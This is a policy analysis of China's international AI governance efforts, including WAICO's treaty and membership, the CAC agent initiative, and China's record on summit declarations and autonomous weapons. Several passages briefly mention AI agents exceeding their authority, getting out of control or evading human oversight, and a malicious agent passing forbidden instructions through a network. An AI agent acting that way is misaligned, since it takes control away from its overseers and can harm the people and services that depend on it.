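NDRC's plan may show what the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) will do. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list", though it notes that the plan does not name WAICO. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told Global Times that the plan puts into practice the proposals China made at the conference (*China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development*, 2026). If Trivium is right, WAICO's initial agenda does not include model testing.

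The initiative from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) concerns how AI agents made by different companies and countries can identify, connect to and work with one another. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026) describes it as a proposal for cooperation rather than a binding agreement. On safety, CAC asks for a governance framework covering an agent's whole life cycle, for "responsible" release and use, and for links between agents never to cross "the red line of human dignity" (人类尊严红线). This is more specific than point 10 because it names a type of system and the stages at which safeguards should apply. But CAC does not define the red line or propose a test for dangerous behavior. The initiative's first item calls for groups of agents to move from "controllable interaction" (可控交互) toward "autonomous collaboration" (自主协同), and does not mention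 human control.

Experts on state television made the initiative sound stricter than its text. According to China Central Television, it sets out principles of trusted identity, traceable behavior and definable liability. Of these, the text mentions only identity, as a subject for research. Ou Zhonghong, a professor at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, explained the danger on the program more clearly than CAC had, saying that one malicious agent could pass false information and forbidden instructions through a whole network and disrupt factories, hospitals or financial platforms.

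Engineers have made more progress than the diplomatic texts suggest. On 21 July, four days after CAC's proposal, Chinese officials presented seven guidance standards for connecting agents and issued the first identity codes, more than 2,000, for agents in key industries. The Hong Kong news service ET Net reports that each code is unique and traceable, and that Russian and Arabic versions of the standards will follow the English one. No other part of point 10 has since taken a form an inspector could check. The standards are voluntary, though, and the codes identify agents without limiting what they do.

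The initiative's name reappeared on 4 November 2026, at a forum on agents during the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Twenty organizations, including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and CAICT, the research academy under MIIT, published a self-discipline pact. Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) ("20 Bodies Including Huawei and Tencent Issue AI Agent Self-Discipline Pact to Guard Against Risks Such as Unauthorized Operations") reports that the pact provides for risk assessment, monitoring and circuit breakers to stop agents from exceeding their authority or getting out of control. It also promises users the final say on important matters. The pact covers more of point 10 than any of the government texts that followed the Action Plan, but the companies wrote it for themselves, and the newspaper mentions no trigger for the circuit breakers and no penalty.

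### A counter-offer to Washington, or an opening?

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, three days before the Chinese plan. According to Geopolitechs, the two plans have common ground on innovation, infrastructure and openness, but the American plan stresses US leadership in setting global standards while the Chinese plan stresses the role of the UN. The American plan also has a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies and proposes exporting full packages of US technology to allies.

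The dates of the two plans are weak evidence that China's was a counter-offer, because Trump had ordered his in January with a deadline of 180 days and the Shanghai conference takes place every July. The contents are better evidence, since nine of the 13 points are about development or access, which matter most to countries without frontier laboratories. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, saw the same approach in the 2026 texts and thinks Beijing no longer tries to be subtle there about recruiting friends outside the West. She doubts that it would put its promises of diversity and equality ahead of its political preferences, citing Taiwan, which is building a language model on local data to reduce its dependence on Chinese ones. A report from Fudan University in Shanghai presents China's offers more favorably but raises a similar concern. It argues that cooperation must not stop at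 equipment purchases, platform access or short courses, or create new technological dependence. It also recommends that developing countries build up tools for evaluating safety, among other things.

Less of the text supports the argument that the plan opens technical cooperation, mainly the clauses on testing, threat information and mutual recognition. The American plan also calls for evaluating frontier models and for research on interpretability. The drafters had also removed the Initiative's sharpest complaints about Washington, which probably made the text easier for American officials to discuss. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, who wrote about the 2026 conference for DigiChina, thinks safety may be one of the few areas where the two countries' interests are beginning to overlap.

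China's later texts weaken that argument. NDRC dropped two of the three clauses and narrowed the third to cybersecurity. CAC's agent initiative has no clause on safety testing either, so the omission is hard to attribute solely to NDRC being an economic planner that leaves testing to CAC and its standards committee, TC260. TC260 did propose a safety assessment system in September 2025, but for domestic use. Threat information is the only one of the three that China has continued to offer to foreign governments. It also requires less trust, because a government can check a reported software flaw itself, whereas accepting a Chinese safety assessment would mean relying on the people who carried it out.

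## The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, the day the Action Plan came out. Unlike the Action Plan, WAICO rests on a treaty, which will legally bind China once it is in force. By November 2026, 38 countries had signed the treaty and China's legislature had ratified it. Official accounts of the treaty describe a body that spreads AI and say very little about restraining it.

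### From proposal to signature

Li warned the World AI Conference that AI could become the exclusive game of a few countries and companies, according to Moscow 24's *РФ и КНР подписали соглашение* (2026), which cites the Russian news agency TASS. Reuters reported at the time that a vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, presented the idea for the organization to representatives of more than 30 countries and said China was considering Shanghai for the headquarters. Those countries included Germany, South Korea and Qatar, none of which is among the first 37 signatories.

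Xi himself promoted the proposal on 1 November 2025 at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Gyeongju, South Korea. Vladimir Putin backed it in talks with Xi in February 2026, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем* (2026) ("Russia Becomes a Co-founder"). Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that on 17 June officials in Beijing announced that China was stepping up preparations and welcomed all parties to join. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster, described the plan as a response to developing countries, which wanted help closing the gap in digital technology and AI.

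Most of the drafting took place out of public view. No country had formally announced that it would join before the signing, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which relays Reuters. The process took less than a year, whereas almost three years passed between President Eisenhower's proposal for an international atomic energy agency in December 1953 and the approval of its statute in October 1956. That agency needed the consent of both the United States and the Soviet Union, and its statute provided for inspectors. WAICO's founders did not have to bring in a rival power, and a treaty with few obligations is quicker to finish.

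Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres in attendance. Many governments sent officials responsible for digital or economic affairs. Kazakhstan's signatory was its minister of AI and digital development, and Indonesia's was its coordinating minister for the economy. Belarus's was its minister of communications and informatization, according to the ministry's *The Republic of Belarus became a co-founder* (2026). Brazil sent Esther Dweck, its minister for management and innovation in public services, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Pakistan and Laos sent their foreign ministers, but the overall choice of signatories suggests that many members expected help with technology more than talks on arms control.

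### Members and absentees

The table combines the list of founders in the Russian outlet 360's *Россия и КНР создали организацию* (2026) with the later signatories in Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). It counts Georgia as Asian, as UN statistics do.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Vietnam |
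| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | None |

These countries number 37. By 9 November the Chinese Foreign Ministry counted 38 and called all of them founding members, including those that signed after the ceremony.

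The 37 members do not include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India, Israel or any member of the European Union. Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have invested heavily in AI, are also not members. Attendance at the Shanghai conference was much broader, with official representatives of 102 countries and international organizations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Thailand's leader attended the opening, but Thailand is not a member.

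China is the only one of these countries whose companies build models close to the frontier. Russian deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko told Interfax that Russia was one of the few countries with its own large language models, but they are well behind the leading ones. For now, a WAICO limit on training frontier models would therefore restrict only Chinese developers.

The other members could still matter as buyers. Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Russia, Ethiopia and Vietnam together have more than a billion people. If WAICO's members agreed to allow only models that had passed a common safety test, American companies would have to submit their models for testing or lose those markets. No member has publicly proposed this.

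### What the founding agreement says

Russia's Foreign Ministry has published the agreement, according to the Russian business site Klerk's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации* (2026). Governments' summaries only outline it. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) covers the organization's legal status, principles, purposes and seat in Shanghai. WAICO is to be an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that promotes cooperation and global governance and keeps AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

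In its press summary, the ministry does not describe the organization's organs, voting rules, funding or dispute settlement, or say how many ratifications the agreement needs to enter into force. The agreement may still contain articles on these matters, since any intergovernmental body needs a way to make decisions and pay its staff, and a press summary would naturally leave out the details.

The agreement most likely contains no right to inspect Chinese laboratories. Neither the Chinese summary nor the Russian accounts mention one. The omission is more telling because such a right would have been the most striking provision in the treaty, and Beijing would have had every reason to advertise it as proof that it was serious about safety.

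Russian officials give more detail on the organization's functions, which Interfax lists as making technical standards more consistent, getting different systems to work together, and encouraging open-source development. The RCC, which links the communications authorities of post-Soviet states, gives the same functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) and includes "promoting safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI solutions" among the objectives. An organization could pursue this objective by recommending good products, without keeping dangerous models off the market.

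Chinese descriptions of WAICO also include matching supply and demand. For example, if a health ministry in Zambia wanted software that reads chest X-rays, WAICO could put it in touch with a supplier and perhaps a lender. Common technical standards would help the software work with the hospital's existing records. Open-source models would let local engineers adapt it without paying for a license. Training, which Chinese texts call "capacity building", would give the ministry people who could do the work. All of this would help Zambia, and much of it would also bring business to Chinese companies.

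The agreement ties WAICO only loosely to the UN. China's Foreign Ministry says that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but many independent organizations do too. China Economic Review, citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, places it outside the UN system. Russia would like closer ties, and its Foreign Ministry told TASS that WAICO should treat the UN as the central platform for discussing AI and support negotiations there, according to Rambler's *Россия присоединилась к созданию новой мировой организации* (2026).

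### Xi's pledges

The day after the signing, Xi made three promises to developing countries in his speech to the conference. China would provide 5,000 AI training places over five years. It would set up centers for cooperation on AI applications with six regional and multilateral groups: BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, the African Union, the Arab League, ASEAN, and CELAC, a group of Latin American and Caribbean countries. It would also help 30 countries use Mazu, a Chinese AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather.

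The training offer of 1,000 places a year is modest. Each of the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, would get seven or eight if China divided them equally. A few well-trained officials could still make a difference to a small ministry. Mazu may be the most valuable of the three, because many poor countries have few weather stations and little computing power for forecasting, and a day's warning of a flood saves lives.

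China made these promises, and published accounts do not describe WAICO as carrying out any of them. The centers will belong to partnerships with regional groups, and several members of those groups have not joined WAICO. A country can apparently benefit from Chinese training or weather warnings without signing the agreement, which gives hesitant governments less reason to sign. None of the three promises concerns model testing.

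### What WAICO would need to enforce a limit

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear facilities. Most of its authority to do so comes from a separate treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each country declares what it has and where. Inspectors then measure the material, attach seals and cameras, and compare what they find with the country's records. The agency aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb.

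If the figures are inconsistent, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors can find that a country has broken its obligations and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The agency itself can withdraw technical assistance and suspend a member's privileges, but it depends on the Council for harsher penalties.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, has no comparable inspectors. Its standards for networks and equipment are voluntary until a country writes them into its own law, which many developing countries do. Its Radio Regulations, which divide up the radio spectrum, are a binding treaty. A country that registers a frequency under them gains international protection against interference, but loses its claim to that protection if it ignores the rules. Countries mostly comply without outside enforcement because a broadcaster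 whose signal interferes with a neighbor's also loses listeners.

| | IAEA | ITU | WAICO, as governments describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Nuclear material | Radio spectrum and network standards | AI cooperation, standards and open source |
| Threshold | Detection of 8 kg of missing plutonium | Frequency bands and power limits | None described |
| Verification | Declarations, inspections, seals and cameras | Mainly complaints from countries that suffer interference | None described |
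| Consequence | Report to the Security Council | Loss of protection for the frequency | None described |

WAICO's stated functions are much closer to the ITU's. If WAICO harmonizes standards for connecting AI systems, members will have their own reasons to comply, since a system that cannot connect to others is less useful. A cap on training would require a way for members to catch violations, because a developer that secretly exceeds the cap may gain a better model.

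To enforce such a cap, WAICO's members would need a further agreement setting a threshold, such as a number of computing operations above which a developer must pass a safety test before training. China would have to declare its large data centers and let inspectors from other member countries visit them. The inspectors' job would be harder than the IAEA's in one respect, because plutonium leaves traces but a chip looks the same after a forbidden training run as after a permitted one. They would need trustworthy logs or equipment that monitored the chips in use.

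The organization would also need the power to rule against China. If WAICO adopted the consensus rule that the 2023 Initiative favors, China could block any finding against itself. The IAEA's board did not need consensus when it voted 27 to 3 in February 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council. China and Russia voted in favor. Cuba and Venezuela voted against, and Algeria, Belarus, Indonesia and South Africa abstained. All six later became founding members of WAICO. Under a consensus rule, Cuba alone could have stopped the report.

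The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards. China, one of the five, voluntarily offers a list of civilian facilities from which the agency may choose. WAICO would differ from the IAEA because the country with the most to inspect is its founder, host and probably its largest funder. Admitting Brazilian or Indonesian inspectors to a Chinese company's data center would be stronger evidence of Beijing's openness to binding limits than anything it has published. But China has little reason to accept such a limit unless Washington accepts a similar one for American companies.

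### A counterweight, and a market

Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's forum on the conference, calls WAICO a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and a "deliberate counterweight" to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly democratic governments that began work in 2020. She also sees WAICO as a way to move developing countries onto China's AI "stack" of chips, cloud services, models and applications. In her view, Xi is betting that a body in Shanghai will attract countries that cannot afford the best American models and dislike following rules they did not help write.

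WAICO's membership largely fits the counterweight argument. But Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the Global Partnership, so at least some governments have treated WAICO as an addition to Western bodies.

Ng and Chan report that George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told the Associated Press that WAICO could be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica. Pax Silica is an American-led framework for cooperation among allies and partners on AI supply chains. Its signatories include Japan, Britain, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India, none of which is among WAICO's first 37 signatories. Pax Silica cannot explain WAICO's origin, because Li proposed WAICO in July 2025 and Pax Silica began late that year. But it may explain why China hurried to finish the treaty in 2026.

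Whether WAICO membership would make countries reliant on China depends on what they adopt. A government that downloads an open-weight model can keep running it whatever Beijing later decides. It would be much more exposed if it bought Chinese cloud services, which a provider can switch off, or trained its engineers only on Chinese tools. WAICO's support for open source therefore reduces the danger that Schaefer describes, but its work matching supply with demand could increase it.

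Schaefer is cautious about the organization's prospects. She writes that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies have not been particularly successful, though she finds this offer more attractive than most. She will not believe it is gaining real traction until a broader range of countries signs. Nine more have signed since the ceremony, but the eight that Fudan University names do not broaden the range much. Vietnam is an important addition because it has a growing electronics industry and good relations with Washington, but no rich democracy has joined.

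Costigan makes a different criticism. She thinks China's growing economic power makes it harder for Beijing to present itself as part of the developing world. China has by far the largest economy in WAICO and nearly all of the members' advanced AI. But she also warns against judging the project by how it sounds in Washington. China's offers of protection against exclusion from the AI economy probably carry more weight in countries without frontier laboratories, which make up most of the world.

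### The case that members make

In the organization's best-known endorsement, Guterres told the conference that technology that will shape humanity's future "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needs a seat at the table, according to Xinhua. This is a strong argument against leaving the rules to the G7 or to American companies. WAICO meets that standard only in part, because its 38 signatories are about a fifth of the UN's members, though Chinese officials say that others may join. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan went further, saying that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI.

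Wang Yi describes the aim as avoiding an "intelligence divide". 吳 (2026) reports in *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與*, for the Hong Kong outlet HK01, that Wang told Pakistan's foreign minister on the evening of the signing that China had worked with like-minded countries so that all countries, especially those in the Global South, would benefit equally from AI. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW was more detached, telling Reuters that China had made inroads in Southeast Asia by offering training and "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

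Russia's reasons are partly commercial. Grigorenko expects membership to help sell Russian AI abroad. He also wants "transparent rules" for technologies that operate across borders, which could cover American platforms as easily as dangerous models. The Russian Foreign Ministry promised to keep improving how the organization works so that it reflects the interests and priorities of *all* members, which suggests that Russia is not confident of its influence over China, the host.

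These governments want access to the technology, a say in the rules, and markets for their own companies. None of them recommends WAICO as a way to stop the development of dangerous AI. Most members have no frontier developers and would lose little by accepting a cap on frontier training if China proposed one, but they did not join to get a cap.

### Ratification and the months since July

China was the first to ratify the agreement. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approved it on 6 November 2026 in a one-sentence decision, and Xinhua's text of that decision contains no reservation. A later Chinese government therefore could not cite an exception claimed at ratification to avoid a duty under the agreement.

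State media presented the speed as proof of sincerity. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026) ("Global AI Governance Depends on Action"), a commentary in Economic Daily, argues that China acted in under four months because governance lags far behind technology and developing countries are badly underrepresented. The speed shows how much Beijing values having the organization, but it would show a willingness to accept limits only if the agreement contained some.

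Russia followed within two weeks. Vesti's *Принято соглашение* (2026) reported on 18 November that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting the agreement and instructed the Foreign Ministry to notify China. China is the depositary, the government that keeps the original and records each country's acceptance. Klerk gives 26 November as the date of both the Russian decree and the agreement's entry into force. The date probably applies only to the decree, since Russia could notify China only after accepting the agreement.

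The organization was still being planned in November. According to Yicai, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters on 9 November that China would push to get it operating and that it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. He spoke of sharing AI's opportunities and of a fairer system of governance, but did not mention testing, risk or human control.

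## What China has signed and declined to sign at the UN and at AI summits

China proposed WAICO and hosts it, which gave Beijing great influence over the founding agreement. At AI summits abroad, it has had to decide whether to sign texts that other governments largely wrote. The table covers nine of these texts, all political declarations without legal force, so a government that ignores one risks only criticism.

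| Date | Text | China | United States | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to Action on military AI, The Hague | Joined | Joined | Put responsible military use higher on the political agenda |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Joined | Joined | Cooperate on identifying frontier risks |
| November 2023 | US-led Political Declaration on military AI | Absent | Joined | Ten measures for responsible use |
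| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration, by leaders | Absent | Joined | Make national AI rules work together |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Attended, did not join | Joined | Work on thresholds for "severe" risks and on joint testing guidelines |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for Action on military AI, Seoul | Attended, did not join | Joined | Human control over nuclear weapons use; legal reviews |
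| February 2025 | Paris statement | Joined | Did not join | Open and inclusive AI; support for UN bodies |
| February 2026 | Pathways to Action on military AI, A Coruña | Attended, did not join | Attended, did not join | 20 principles, including testing and clear chains of command |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Joined | Joined | Voluntary projects on access, skills and security |

China joined four of the nine texts and the United States joined seven. The lists of endorsers come from the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) for Paris, the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) for New Delhi, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation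 and Inclusivity* (2024) lists the ministers' countries in its first lines. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, gives both countries' choices on the military texts from The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Of the nine texts, the Bletchley Declaration has the strongest language on frontier AI. Its signatories recognized a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". By signing, China accepted alignment as a problem in an intergovernmental text more than two years before Xi spoke publicly about AI and loss of control. Others probably drafted the clause, so it is weaker evidence of Chinese leaders' concerns than Xi's own words, but Beijing could have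 objected to it.

The declaration committed China to little. The signatories resolved to build "respective" domestic policies and agreed that these might differ with national circumstances and law. They gave developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety testing but did not require governments to mandate it.

Six months later in Seoul, ministers were more specific. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that 27 countries and the EU agreed to work together to define when an AI system poses a "severe risk", for example because it can evade human oversight. A binding limit would need such a threshold. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement.

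China may have stayed out because it did not want to help set thresholds. Joining the ministers would also have meant endorsing the work of a group that had not included China, since they were carrying out the themes of a declaration that leaders of ten countries and the EU had adopted the previous day. According to Wikiwand's *AI Seoul Summit 2024*, that declaration promotes a code of conduct that came from the G7.

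One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, went further than its government by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, along with 15 other developers. According to the UK government, the signatories promised to set thresholds, with input from governments and safety institutes, beyond which they would consider risks unmanageable. The pledge was voluntary, but Zhipu's signature suggests that Beijing did not object to a Chinese firm discussing thresholds with foreigners.

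The Paris statement suited China much better. It centers on access, open models and developing countries, and its signatories recommitted to two new UN bodies on AI. Its short paragraph on safety commends the Seoul summits, so China praised a process whose 2024 results it had not joined. According to RTHK (2025), Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing told the summit that China would work with others on security and share its achievements in AI.

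China signed the Paris summit statement, but the United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech there. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address the harder questions of national security.

China and the United States both joined the New Delhi Declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs lists as having the support of 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The declaration is about two pages long and uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "safety". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. After the refusals in Paris, the two governments with the leading AI companies could agree on a text again, but only on one that did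 not mention frontier risk.

### Resolutions, a panel and a dialogue at the UN

China has often argued that AI rules belong at the UN, where it has backed the main texts on civilian AI and written one itself. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on capacity-building for poorer countries. Each government co-sponsored the other's draft, and both resolutions passed without a vote. Neither is binding or covers military AI.

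The Chinese resolution encourages an open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. This wording is a milder version of China's complaint about American chip controls, and the United States could co-sponsor the resolution because it contains no request for any country to lift a restriction.

In September 2024 Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan in New York, which included a promise to hold ten training and seminar programs for developing countries by the end of 2025. That December China launched a group of like-minded UN members with Zambia, which later became a founder of WAICO. Outsiders can check the number of training programs. The plan also listed safe and controllable AI among its aims, but it set no comparable target for safety.

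The UN bodies that China endorsed in Paris are the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly set their terms in August 2025, again without a vote. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarize research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. They may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue, a meeting of governments and other interested parties, for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body covers military AI or can require a laboratory to open its models to inspection.

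China's support for the panel and the Dialogue, which it repeated in its 2025 Action Plan, therefore requires little of it, but the United States has offered less. An American official told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to exercise centralized control over AI. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed.

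The Security Council could do more than the General Assembly because its decisions can bind every UN member. In 2004, China voted for a Council resolution that ordered all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. A similar resolution could require states to control the most dangerous AI models, and China could veto any version it disliked.

China has used the Security Council to describe the risks of AI. At the Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun called for systems of risk warning and response, and said that humans must be able to stop AI at critical moments. He also accused some developed countries of maliciously obstructing other countries' technological development. His speech already contained much of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced three months later. Zhang wanted the UN to coordinate guiding principles,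 a much weaker role than the Council's powers would allow.

### Three declarations on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. The summits are useful for understanding China's choices because the same two governments led them while the texts became more specific.

China and the United States both signed the 2023 Call to Action on the responsible military use of AI. Its signatories stressed the need to put responsible use higher on the political agenda (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). Reuters called the document "modest" and reported that China recommended working through the UN (*US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, South China Morning Post). Later that year, 45 countries joined a separate American-led declaration with ten measures, and the South China Morning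 Post described China as "notably absent".

The 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul produced a more substantive document, the Blueprint for Action. RSIS (2025) highlights its provisions on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, legal reviews of military AI, and the governance of data. China was one of about 30 governments that sent representatives to the summit but did not back the document, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024).

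It is doubtful that the nuclear clause kept China from signing the 2024 agreement, although the headline of Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) suggests it did. Two months later, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. RSIS notes that the 2026 text also omitted the clause, and China still did not sign. China does resist the subject at the UN, where every nuclear-armed state, including China, voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear weapons.

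The 2026 text, Pathways to Action, takes account of military interests. Its first paragraph describes how military AI can reduce danger to soldiers and improve the protection of civilians (REAIM, 2026). The principle on sharing information about national oversight applies only "where consistent with national security", according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Of the 85 countries present, 35 signed on the day, and the Spanish government's list of signatories has since grown to 45.

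China's delegate, Li Chijiang of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, told the summit that weapon systems must always remain under human control. He also said China would advance the "intelligentization" of its forces without joining an arms race. The ministry's readout, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, does not explain why China didn't sign.

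Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter who was not speaking for the government, did offer reasons. He wrote that the principles were vague and could entrench Western dominance, and that China is catching up in military AI and needs to preserve room for independent development. He also wrote that the text had limited value because it lacked practical binding force. These reasons are hard to reconcile, since a vague, non-binding text would leave China free to develop military AI independently. They make more sense if Beijing expects such principles to become binding rules later. The endorsements of Georgia, Kenya, Pakistan and Senegal, which all later joined WAICO, also weaken the charge of Western dominance.

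### The proposed ban on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms causing excessive or indiscriminate harm. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. Governments have come closer to negotiating a binding prohibition in this area of AI than in any other, and China has supported one on paper for longer than most major military powers.

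In 2016 China called for a binding protocol modeled on the convention's 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons. China's acceptance of the laser ban counts in its favor, because a Chinese arms company had been marketing a laser that could damage eyesight. In 2018 its delegation backed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, described the position that year as "strategic ambiguity".

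China set out its definition in a 2018 working paper and repeated it in 2022, when it divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which a legal instrument should ban, and "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five characteristics:

- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes or exercises control during the entire process of carrying out its task.
- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
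- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns by itself and expands its capabilities beyond human expectations.

An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous as long as it stays under human control, people can suspend it at any time, and its use follows international humanitarian law.

A hypothetical drone circles over a battlefield looking for armored vehicles. An officer marks a 10-by-10-kilometer square on a map, loads images of enemy tanks and launches the drone. For the next six hours, its software compares its camera footage with the images, and the drone dives at the first match without human approval. The officer can recall it by radio.

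| Characteristic | The drone | Does it meet the description? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Carries a warhead | Yes |
| No human control in the entire process | An officer chose the place, time and type of target | Probably not |
| Impossible to terminate | Has a radio recall | No |
| Indiscriminate | Attacks only what matches the images | No, unless it often mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks |
| Self-evolving | Runs fixed software | No |

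The drone has one of the five characteristics, so it would be legal under the Chinese proposal, even though no person decides which vehicle to destroy or checks whether anyone is standing beside it. It would also be legal if the officer loaded images of soldiers instead.

If the enemy jams the radio, nobody can suspend the drone, so it no longer fits China's description of an acceptable weapon. But it still lacks several characteristics of an unacceptable one, and it falls between the two categories. Such cases will be common, because jamming is one of the main reasons armies want drones that can finish an attack alone. A treaty that used China's definition would need a further rule for them, for example that a drone must break off its attack when it loses contact.

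A weapon that met all five descriptions would be little use to an army because it would attack its owner's troops as well as the enemy's and could not be called off. Using one would also already be illegal for China, which has belonged since 1983 to a protocol to the Geneva Conventions that prohibits indiscriminate attacks. The proposed ban would therefore add almost nothing to China's existing obligations.

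The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a much wider ban, covering unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). This would make the soldier-hunting version of the drone illegal but allow the tank-hunting version with restrictions, perhaps on the area it may search and for how long.

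China has also been cautious in votes. In December 2023, it abstained on the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which only recorded concerns and asked the Secretary-General for a report. The United States voted in favor.

The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which Guterres had wanted governments to conclude by the end of the year. Governments instead gave an expert group two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument was "not closed", A News reported. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had voted at the General Assembly in October to call for negotiations.

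The CCW works by consensus, so China, as a member, could have blocked even this mandate and did not. That is weak evidence of support, since Russia and the United States could have blocked it too. In its appeal, Human Rights Watch blames the long stalemate on "some states" that exploit the consensus rule, but does not name them. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted governments in favor of a treaty, but such lists do not show how strong a treaty each government wants, and a government can favor one as narrow as the one China has described.

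Verification would be difficult under any definition, and the CCW has no inspectors. The same drone can attack with or without an officer's approval, depending on a few lines of software that an inspector on the battlefield could not see.

### Why China joins some texts and not others

China joins texts that state aims, describe dangers or promise help to developing countries, but it has stayed out of those that move toward specific measures, such as thresholds for severe risk, legal reviews of weapons or clear chains of command. Its one binding commitment to an AI body, the WAICO agreement, fits this pattern because governments have not described it as containing any limits.

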